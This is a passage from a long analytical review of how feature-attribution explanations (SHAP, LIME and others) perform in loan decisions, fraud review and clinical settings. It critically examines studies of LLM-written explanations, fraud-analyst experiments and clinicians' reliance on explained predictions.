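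The evidence for that last claim depends on what the simpler model is. In the loan data that Pratama and Tseng used, a logistic regression made many more errors than a random forest. Among 6,517 test cases, the regression wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers and missed 473 defaults, while the forest wrongly flagged 44 and missed 370. But a logistic regression is much more restricted than a neural network or a set of boosted trees with monotone constraints, which can still learn curves and many interactions. Zest does not report how much those constraints reduce accuracy.

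To show that its reasons are accurate, Zest tested them on one of its underwriting models. It took refused applicants whose letters listed a given reason, replaced the features behind that reason with values from approved borrowers, and rescored them. In its example, an applicant, Marie, has a 58% predicted risk of default, mainly because of recent delinquencies. With approved borrowers' delinquency records, her predicted risk falls to 27% and the reason drops out of the top five. Across eight reasons, the average improvement in score ranged from 15% for overdue collection accounts to 53% for credit limits, and every reason moved down the list by at least five places on average.

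This is much weaker evidence than the FinRegLab study. Zest doesn't say how many applicants it tested, and it reports only averages, which could hide many individual failures. It also doesn't compare the effect of changing the stated reasons with the effect of changing other features. Refused applicants tend to have worse records than approved ones in most respects, so replacing almost any group of features with approved borrowers' values should improve their scores. The test shows that the stated reasons mattered, but not that they mattered more than other features.

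Zest's position is also inconsistent. It criticises "drop one", in which a lender replaces one feature and measures how the score changes, because the technique misses interactions. Zest's own test does the same with a group of features. That is a sensible way to check a reason, but it is hard to accept the measurement as proof of a reason while rejecting it as a way to find one.

Zest also claims that its methods, unlike LIME, involve no approximation of the model. This matters legally because the CFPB's withdrawn circular had warned about explanations that only approximate the model. The claim is fair for tree models, since TreeSHAP can compute exact values for a chosen background. Zest uses integrated gradients for neural networks, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the applicant. This method uses the real model, but software must estimate the total from a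 limited number of steps (Katakam used fifty), and the result depends on the baseline.

Monotonicity constraints guarantee that a reason points in a consistent direction, but they don't determine which reasons belong in a letter either. A logistic regression is already monotone, yet 77.3% of the SHAP lists for a logistic regression on the home equity data contained nothing useful. The two lenders whose different rules produced identical attributions also had monotone models.

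### From numbers to sentences

Some developers now have a large language model write an explanation from the attributions instead of converting them into reason codes. The software computes the attributions, selects the largest few and puts them in a prompt with instructions, such as to mention only the listed features and invent no figures. The language model then writes a short paragraph. Every step can lose or distort information, even if the attributions are perfect.

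Pratama and Tseng built such a system on their loan data and checked its output. They rescaled the SHAP and LIME values for each applicant, averaged them and passed the top four features to the language model. The top four features by SHAP accounted for 72% of the total attribution on average, so keeping only four left out more than a quarter of it. The prompt also included the applicant's details and two general lists of important features. They instructed the model to explain in two or three plain sentences how at least three named features changed the risk.

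They audited one case in detail. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model estimated a 94% probability of default.

| Feature | Attribution | What the generated text claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33, by far the largest | Nothing |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Business venture | −0.07 | Raises risk |
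| Income | −0.06 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01, not among the four drivers supplied | Raises risk |

The paragraph was fluent and gave the right overall level of risk, but it omitted the main reason, reversed the direction of three others, and cited age, which had almost no effect. US law bans age discrimination in lending, and a lender that sent this paragraph would have wrongly told the applicant that their age had counted against them.

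Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model fell back on common beliefs about lending, such as that ventures are risky. This explanation is plausible for the venture but less so for a high income. They also blame unstable attributions, because income raised the risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest. This is weak evidence of instability, because an attribution compares an applicant with a background. Even in a stable model, income would get a positive value for people with below-average incomes and a negative one for those above average, which could easily produce an even split.

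They acknowledge that one case can't give a failure rate. The language model was phi-2, a small model that Microsoft released in 2023, and current models are far more capable. The audit does show that restrictive instructions can fail and that repeatable output can be wrong, since the system would produce the same wrong paragraph every time with the settings they used.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from larger language models on a simpler task. They trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. Then they gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the ranked features for 500 applicants and told them to return the same list in the same order. In 3,000 attempts, the models never changed the order. Their only mistake was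 changing delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months, which in a real letter would be a false statement about someone's credit history.

Copying a list is much easier than writing about it. The task involved no sentences or claims about direction, so the models could not make the sign errors that Pratama and Tseng found. Together, the two studies do not establish how often a good current model makes mistakes when it turns attributions into prose.

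A lender can catch many of the errors without knowing that rate. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on each generated text: it must mention only features that the software supplied, every stated direction must match the sign of the attribution, and the largest driver must appear. Their faulty paragraph fails all three. When a text fails, the system can use a fixed template instead. For a US denial letter, the template may be the better choice from the start, since the law doesn't require a direction and a standard phrase that leaves it out can't state the wrong one.

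Geng and colleagues also left out the ranking, giving the language models only the applicant's details, the predicted risk and the actual outcome of the loan, and asked for the four features that had mattered most. Picking four of the 24 at random would get 17% of them right on average. For the logistic regression, GPT-4-turbo got 20%, while Claude and Gemini got 6% and 7%, well below chance. For the boosted trees, the three scored between 10% and 23%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the best scores to 52% and 38%.

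The scores below chance may partly reflect an unusual answer key. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value without subtracting an average, which can rank a feature with large values first for nearly everyone. But the language models did little better on the boosted trees, where the key was ordinary SHAP values. They had no access to the model that scored the loan and were choosing reasons that sound sensible for one. An underwriter who pastes an application into a chatbot and asks why the lender's model refused it will get the same kind of answer.

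## Experiments with fraud analysts

Software can check whether an attribution matches a model, but not whether it helps an analyst make better decisions. To test that, researchers have to show analysts attributions and count the mistakes the analysts make. An application-grounded evaluation does this with the real task, real data and the professionals who do the work. Cheaper studies use students or online workers, or an easier task such as guessing what the model will predict. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 explainable AI papers by keyword and found only 128 that reported any human study.

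Fraud review suits experiments with analysts because researchers can usually tell whether a payment was fraudulent by whether the cardholder later disputed it. They can show analysts old payments and score their decisions.

### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to review 1,300 past payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had given all the payments scores in the uncertain middle band, which people normally review. The researchers chose the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent.

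The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data and score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and attributes each change in the prediction to the feature used at that split. Each explanation listed six of the model's 111 features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

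| Analysts saw | Reviews | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Good payments blocked | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

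Analysts who saw the model's score worked a quarter faster than with data alone, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, to barely above chance. Adding explanations to the score restored between 5 and 9 of those points, and analysts were still faster than with data alone. This seems to be evidence that explanations reverse some of the loss in accuracy caused by showing a score by itself.

This evidence is weak, though. None of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level that Jesus and colleagues used. They chose the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, so the experiment would often miss a real gain of 8 points. The drop in accuracy when the score appeared was significant at the 10% level, with a p-value of 0.08, but would not be at the more usual 5% level.

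The analysts also rated LIME's explanations the least helpful for deciding quickly. These explanations varied little, using only 34 of the 111 features. The most common feature appeared in 90% of them, so it could do little to separate fraudulent payments from the rest. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45% of its explanations.

### A design closer to the job

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen. They changed the parts of the original experiment that had differed from the analysts' normal work, and added some controls.

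| | First experiment | Second experiment | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15% | This is the actual rate in the review band |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst | The live system has all three |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related rates | Money lost through wrong decisions | Errors differ in cost |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features | To see whether the content matters |
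| Reviews per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | To detect smaller effects |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | To compare confidence with and without explanations |
| Interviews | None | All three analysts | To learn how they used the explanations |

The new measure is called percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

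$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[B_i(\beta + \delta\lambda) + M_i\,\alpha\bigr]\,v_i}{\sum_i L_i\,(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$. $L_i$ is 1 if the payment is legitimate, $B_i$ is 1 if the analyst blocked a legitimate payment, and $M_i$ is 1 if the analyst approved a fraudulent one; otherwise each is 0. A good customer's future business is worth $\lambda = 3$ times the current purchase. A blocked customer abandons the purchase with probability $\beta = 0.5$ and never comes back with probability $\delta = 0.1$. A missed fraud costs $\alpha = 3$ times its value. (The paper writes $\alpha$ as negative because it is a penalty, but the formula works only if it is positive.) Blocking a legitimate payment therefore costs 0.8 times its value, and missing a fraud of the same size costs nearly four times as much.

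Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × 4 × $100 = $34,000. If she misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 good payments, she loses $2,400 + $800 = $3,200, a PDR of 9.4%, and her accuracy is 82%. A colleague who approves every payment without looking is more accurate, at 85%, but loses more money: $4,500, a PDR of 13.2%.

The numbers used in the formula are partly guesses. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues took them from the retailer's data where they could and from conversations with the analysts where they couldn't, according to an earlier, longer version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They report that other plausible values did not change their conclusions.

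| Analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
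| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time the score improved accuracy, but none of the explanations significantly changed PDR, accuracy or how often analysts escalated a case, compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made reviews significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds.

The reported times include ten minutes that the researchers added for every escalated case to cover the senior analyst's work. Without that addition, the average review took about 44 seconds with data alone, 38 with the score and 48 with SHAP. So most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations, while most of the delay with SHAP came from the analysts' own reviews taking longer.

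Explanations did affect the analysts' confidence. Analysts gave the highest confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. Analysts were most confident with LIME, and their decisions with it also led to the largest losses, although the difference in losses could be due to chance.

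Analysts lost no more money with placebo explanations than with real ones, which casts doubt on the idea that the content of an explanation guides decisions. The placebos listed irrelevant facts, such as the last digit of the card number or whether the shipping address contained "ave", and the analysts rated this information as much worse. However, SHAP was the first type of explanation they saw and the placebos were the last, so by then they may have learned to ignore the part of the screen that showed explanations.

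In the interviews, the analysts asked for context, such as how often the highlighted features had matched past decisions. They also wanted the explanation to rearrange the screen around the relevant data instead of adding another panel to read.

### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from the first experiment's and attribute the difference to their better design. Part of the contrast comes from how they describe the earlier result. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two experiments differ more clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other.

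The new measure and the lower fraud rate would not have reversed the result if the analysts' error rates had stayed the same. If we apply the error rates from the first experiment to a queue with 15% fraud, using the new costs and treating all payments as equal in value, the analysts would lose about 14% with the score alone and about 12% with any of the three explanations, so the explanations would still look useful.

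The change was in how the analysts behaved when they had only the score. They caught 25% of the fraud in the first experiment and 49% in the second. The 2022 version of the paper suggests a plausible reason, that analysts who are used to a low fraud rate do badly when half the payments are fraudulent. In the first experiment they passed about 77% of payments as legitimate, which would be sensible at the fraud rate they usually see. But by the second experiment they had also gained practice, and they could now escalate the cases they found hardest. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

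The second design is preferable even if this remains unsettled, because a bank wants to know how analysts perform with the fraud rate and choices they face in their actual work.

### Models in place of analysts

Because analysts' time is expensive, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried replacing the analysts with models. Each simulated user was a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that was given the same information as an analyst, namely the payment, the score and one kind of explanation. It learned to detect fraud from 1,000 payments in the second experiment and then judged 500 others.

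The simulated users had a PDR of 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the score alone. The margins of error overlapped widely, so, as in the human experiment, none of the explanations beat the score alone. Martin and colleagues suggest running such simulations first to choose which explanations to test on people.

Agreement on a null result is weak evidence for the simulation, since one too crude to detect anything would also have agreed. The simulated users were poor substitutes for analysts on individual payments. Martin and colleagues measured how well the simulated users predicted which payments an analyst would call fraudulent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulated users scored between 0.68 and 0.73, and the fraud score alone scored between 0.70 and 0.73.

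An explanation is calculated from the payment and the model, so it adds few new facts about the case. If it helps a person, it probably does so by directing her attention to the right two or three facts among a hundred. This would not help a random forest, which can process all hundred.

Based on the simulation, someone could test whether analysts would save time by reading only the explanation. When the researchers removed the payment data and left only the score and the explanation, PDR hardly changed for TreeInterpreter (7.2%) and rose to 9.7% for SHAP, within the margin of error. It rose significantly for LIME, to 15.2%. The analysts' comments count against the idea, because they said that nearly every feature matters when they check that a payment is legitimate.

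### Eight versions of the Shapley value

The earlier experiments treated SHAP as one method. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, along with a control condition that had no explanation. The eight were the seven described earlier, with the fixed baseline split into one version that sets absent features to zero and one that sets them to their averages.

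The study's 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews. Only 5 were professional fraud analysts, although 25 had come across Shapley values before. Only one of the five datasets contained real card payments, although the abstract describes a realistic fraud-detection environment. The other four were public datasets on maternal health, German loans, home equity credit and income. Participants used the screen modelled on professional fraud tools, which charted the four largest attributions and let them look up the other features. After each decision, they rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The layout was the same in every version, so any difference between versions had to come from the numbers shown.

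The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. For example, if participants felt strongly confident about 40% of cases when they saw no explanation, the odds would be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.55 would raise the odds by 55%, to 1.03, but it would raise the probability by only just over a quarter, from 40% to 51%.

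In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and bold marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 | **0.57** |
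| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | **1.49** | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 | **0.79** |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | **1.58** | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual search | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Filtered | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | **1.30** | **0.68** |

No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about half, and these increases remained statistically significant after correcting for testing eight versions at once. The filtered version's smaller increase did not. Explanations did not reliably speed up the slowest reviews, and the zero-baseline version made a typical review about 16% longer.

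Participants became more confident without becoming more accurate, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call a severe risk of automation bias. Their evidence doesn't establish automation bias, because it doesn't show that explanations made participants follow the model more often when it was wrong. Participants did make far more mistakes when the model's score was far off, but those cases may have been hard for everyone, and this pattern is not an effect of the explanations.

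Still, the gap between confidence and accuracy has now appeared with different people and tasks. The three professional analysts showed it, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports it outside fraud. Participants in that study became more accurate when they saw an AI prediction, then more confident but no more accurate when they saw the explanation.

The effect on confidence also depends on what the explanation shows. The uniform and marginal versions used the same charts and wording as the conditional one but left confidence almost unchanged, so a bar chart alone isn't enough to raise people's confidence.

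### What the usual measures predicted

Developers often use automatic measures to choose between attribution methods. A deletion test removes the top-ranked features one by one and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test adds them back. Other measures record how stable the attributions are when the inputs change slightly, how much they differ between cases on opposite sides of the threshold, and how concentrated they are on a few features. Developers tend to assume that explanations that score well on these measures will also be easier to use.

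Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no positive association between any of the measures and clarity or confidence after controlling for case difficulty and participant experience. Attributions concentrated on a few features, which should be easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

The individual versions show the same mismatch. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing of the eight. The filtered version ranked first for insertion, concentration and contrast between cases, but they found it confusing too. The clearest version, joint-marginal, ranked in the middle on most measures.

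Deletion and insertion tests can still be useful, because they try to measure faithfulness, and a faithful explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing. A bank needs to check faithfulness and clarity separately. It also can't use clarity as a substitute for measuring people's accuracy, since neither clear nor confusing explanations changed how often they were right.

The researchers recommend the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions to designers for clarity, but warn against the conditional version because it inflates confidence. Their figures make joint-marginal the easiest to defend, since it was the clearest, did not significantly raise confidence, and had the highest estimate for accuracy, though that estimate is too uncertain to count for much. A mathematician would probably choose it last because it breaks every link between features.

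### No effect, or too few analysts to see one

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that explanations have no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. An equivalence test can help distinguish these two cases. The researcher decides in advance which differences would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out larger ones.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy tested whether SHAP helps people judge a model's alerts. In their larger experiment, 102 students judged whether alerts were correct, first without SHAP and then with it. They were right 59% of the time without it and 61% with it, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. This is evidence of little or no effect, but the participants were undergraduates predicting incomes from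 five features, and people with so few facts to read hardly need help finding the important ones.

A second experiment, with 57 participants and 13 features, also found no significant gain, but SHAP did change what participants thought about. For one case, 11 of 29 participants who saw SHAP mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't see SHAP.

The 2024 experiment with professionals had 500 reviews per condition, enough to measure a difference in accuracy to within about 5 points, so a large gain in accuracy from SHAP is unlikely. The effect on fraud caught is less certain because each condition had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 11 points less fraud with SHAP than with the score alone, but the margin of error is about 16 points, so the true effect could be a serious loss or a modest gain. The effect on PDR is also uncertain. The intervals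 that Martin and colleagues published imply that SHAP could have cut losses by about 2 points or raised them by about 3. A 2-point cut would be worthwhile on a base of 9%.

These margins are also too narrow, because they treat the reviews as independent when the same three analysts did all of them. One of the three worked much faster than the others. The experiment can show how these analysts responded, but it provides little evidence of how much analysts in general differ.

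The 2026 study's accuracy estimate has the same problem. If participants were right 75% of the time without explanations, the interval for the conditional version would run from about 67% to 81%. The study can rule out a dramatic improvement but not a gain of 3 points, which would mean 15 more correct decisions a day for a team handling 500 daily alerts.

Longer use might also change the results. The three professionals could spare only a few hours a week, and nobody told them during the experiment which decisions they had got wrong. In interviews, they said such feedback was an important part of their normal work. An analyst who sees thousands of attributions and learns the outcomes might learn to recognise when a pattern of bars is misleading. Participants in the 2026 study got faster with practice but no more accurate, though that experiment was also short.

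Both experiments with the retailer used only the middle band of scores, where the model was uncertain. Explanations could be more useful where a model makes a high-confidence error, because an absurd top driver might reveal the mistake. No one in this line of research has tested this with fraud analysts.

This body of evidence is smaller than the number of papers suggests. Sérgio Jesus of Feedzai is an author of the 2021, 2023 and 2026 papers and of both versions of the second retailer experiment, and the first three projects share one retailer, one model and three analysts. The main concern is that one company's screens and one retailer's customers may be unusual, so teams at other companies need to repeat the work. Commercial bias is less of a concern, because Feedzai sells fraud software and had little to gain from finding that explanations don't help.

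### Evidence from other fraud and laundering teams

Studies elsewhere tend to report better results, mostly because they measure something else. The most substantial, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from live work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. It describes a system for finding money mules, customers whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. The bank replaced fixed rules with boosted trees that use 280 features. For each alert, TreeSHAP calculates the attributions, and a language model turns the ten largest into a short summary of the red flags for the analyst.

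Analysts confirmed 89% of the new alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. The number of alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mules rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month. The analysts said the written accounts made alerts easier to work through than charts of SHAP values did.

The bank changed the model and the explanation together, so the improvement may be entirely due to the model. The measure is also flawed, because it counts an alert as a success when an analyst confirms it after reading a fluent list of reasons for suspicion. If explanations raise analysts' confidence without raising their accuracy, as in the experiments, some of the extra confirmed alerts could involve innocent customers. The bank adds confirmed cases to its training data, so the next model would learn to repeat any such mistakes.

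In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 people with experience in areas such as virtual assets and compliance compared two explanations of the same alerts about cryptocurrency transactions. One summarised the transaction's features, and the other, which the researchers had developed, described the path the money took and why it looked suspicious. The participants rated the second explanation higher for trust, clarity and usefulness, but the researchers didn't test whether it led to better decisions. Some of the published significance levels are also impossible, because a t-value of 2.3 can't give a p-value below 0.001, however many people take part.

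That study's argument is stronger than its evidence. A large transfer is seldom suspicious by itself, but it may be when the recipient immediately sends the money on to twenty new accounts. A list of separate features can't show that sequence unless a developer has built a feature to capture it. This may be one reason attributions add so little for analysts who can read the transaction history.

Analysts in a related field seem to look beyond the explanation. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), a study of analysts who judge whether crimes share an offender, reports that they frequently checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional methods. A fraud analyst with three minutes per alert has less time for such checks.

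OCBC could measure the effect of its written explanations by hiding them from analysts for a random half of alerts. It could then partly check the analysts' decisions against police seizure orders, which the bank already uses as training labels and which don't depend on what the analysts read.

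## Experiments and interviews with clinicians

Many hospital studies of explanations measure whether clinicians accept a model's advice, because that is easier to record than whether the advice improved their decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur et al., 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, using a model that predicts how much blood a patient will need during chest surgery. If the hospital sets aside too little, staff may have to find more during the operation, while setting aside too much ties up blood that other patients could use.

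The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before surgery. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the model's recommendation and decided again. They did this for six cases in each of three formats: the recommendation alone, with a SHAP chart, and with both a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Participants saw the formats in different orders (a counterbalanced design) so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one format.

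Hur and colleagues measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final order} - \text{first order}}{\text{recommended order} - \text{first order}}$$

A surgeon who plans to order 4 units, sees a recommendation of 2 and settles on 3 has moved halfway to the recommendation, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the surgeon ignores the advice and 1 if the surgeon adopts it fully. The first three columns of the table combine the published averages for senior doctors, fellows and residents.

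| Format | Weight of advice | Trust | Satisfaction | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0.50 | 25.7 | 18.6 | 60.3 |
| With SHAP chart | 0.61 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 68.5 |
| With SHAP chart and clinical explanation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 72.7 |

Acceptance varied widely among clinicians, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the SHAP chart raised it by roughly a third of a standard deviation, and the chart plus the clinical explanation by about two thirds. Senior doctors' acceptance rose most, from 0.34 with the recommendation alone to 0.73 with both. Acceptance changed little among clinicians in surgical departments (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58), and those differences could easily be due to chance.

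The clinical explanation always came with the SHAP chart, so nobody can tell whether the chart contributed to the best result. A fourth format, with the clinical explanation but no chart, would have shown whether it did.

None of these measures captures whether the clinician's decision was accurate. The surgeon who moved from 4 units to 3 made a better decision if the patient turns out to need 2 and a worse one if the patient needs 5, but the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. Trust, satisfaction and usability scores come from questionnaires about the system. They correlated with acceptance, but a clinician can give high scores to a system that recommends the wrong amount of blood.

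Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues also found that healthcare workers gave a model's advice more weight when it came with an explanation (*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, 2022). To learn whether this helps patients, researchers have to compare the clinicians' answers with what happened.

### Risk factors and correct predictions

The best-known attempt to do this with tabular data is *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018), which studied low blood oxygen under anaesthesia. Scott Lundberg, the first author, also co-created SHAP. The researchers trained boosted trees on records of more than 50,000 procedures at two hospitals to predict whether a patient's oxygen saturation would fall to 92% or lower, either at any time during the operation or within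 the next five minutes.

The display showed the risk and the factors behind it. In one example, the odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times the normal odds. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) by 1.4 and other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. Attributions that add on the log-odds scale multiply when converted to odds.

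Five practising anaesthetists estimated the risk of low oxygen in recorded cases. Each saw the model's risk estimate and explanation for about half of the cases and only the patient's data for the rest. Lundberg and colleagues scored the anaesthetists' estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case followed by low oxygen gets a higher estimate than one that isn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

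| Prediction | Anaesthetists with data only | Anaesthetists with risk and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The gains are large, but the anaesthetists never saw the risk without the explanation, so the design can't separate the effects of the two. The last column suggests that the risk could account for all the improvement. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the model's predicted risk every time would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the anaesthetists who had both.

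Lundberg and colleagues conclude from this gap that when anaesthetists moved their estimate away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The averages show only that the adjustments made the estimates worse on balance. Lundberg and colleagues also extrapolate that the system could help US anaesthetists anticipate an extra 2.4 million episodes of low oxygen a year. That figure assumes doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes, and it also reflects the combined effect of showing the risk and the explanation.

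*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in the field, but that the prediction models remained "largely unadopted at the bedside".

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) also tested the prediction and the explanation together, so its results do not show how much the explanation contributed. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assessed ten real patients with lung cancer. They predicted whether the disease would come under control, first unaided and then with the model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, which is 16 more correct answers out of 200. They recognised 87% of the patients whose disease came under control, up from 72%, but were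 slightly worse at recognising the others. Some of the improvement may also have come from assessing each patient a second time.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has a design that could separate them. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose unaided, then saw the model's dose, and finally saw the explanation. For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the real explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature. The faulty explanations work as placebos, like those in the second fraud experiment. But the study compared real and faulty explanations using a benefit score that combines the dose's accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so an explanation that only made clinicians more confident could still appear useful.

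### Heat maps and biased models

Researchers in medical imaging have made the comparison that the anaesthesia and lung cancer studies lack. They usually explain a model's output with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced that output. A heat map is a feature attribution whose features are regions of the image.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two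 cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, which the researchers randomly presented with or without heat maps. In three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased.

The heat maps showed the AI's bias by highlighting plainly irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

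The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses. Its last row comes from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each assessed 25 brain scans, as described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026).

| Participants and model | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
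| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heat maps raised it by about 2. That gain was not statistically significant; its 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one. The neurosurgeons gained 5 points from the prediction and less than 1 from the heat map, and the gain from the heat map could be due to chance. Their model was right 88% of the time, so once they had seen its prediction, they had little more to gain by following it.

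More detailed explanations did not consistently increase clinicians' trust or accuracy in a study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*. The 28 clinicians saw breast scans with a diagnosis alone, then with probabilities, then with the tumour's location, and finally with two levels of confidence in that location. They all saw the explanations in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the results.

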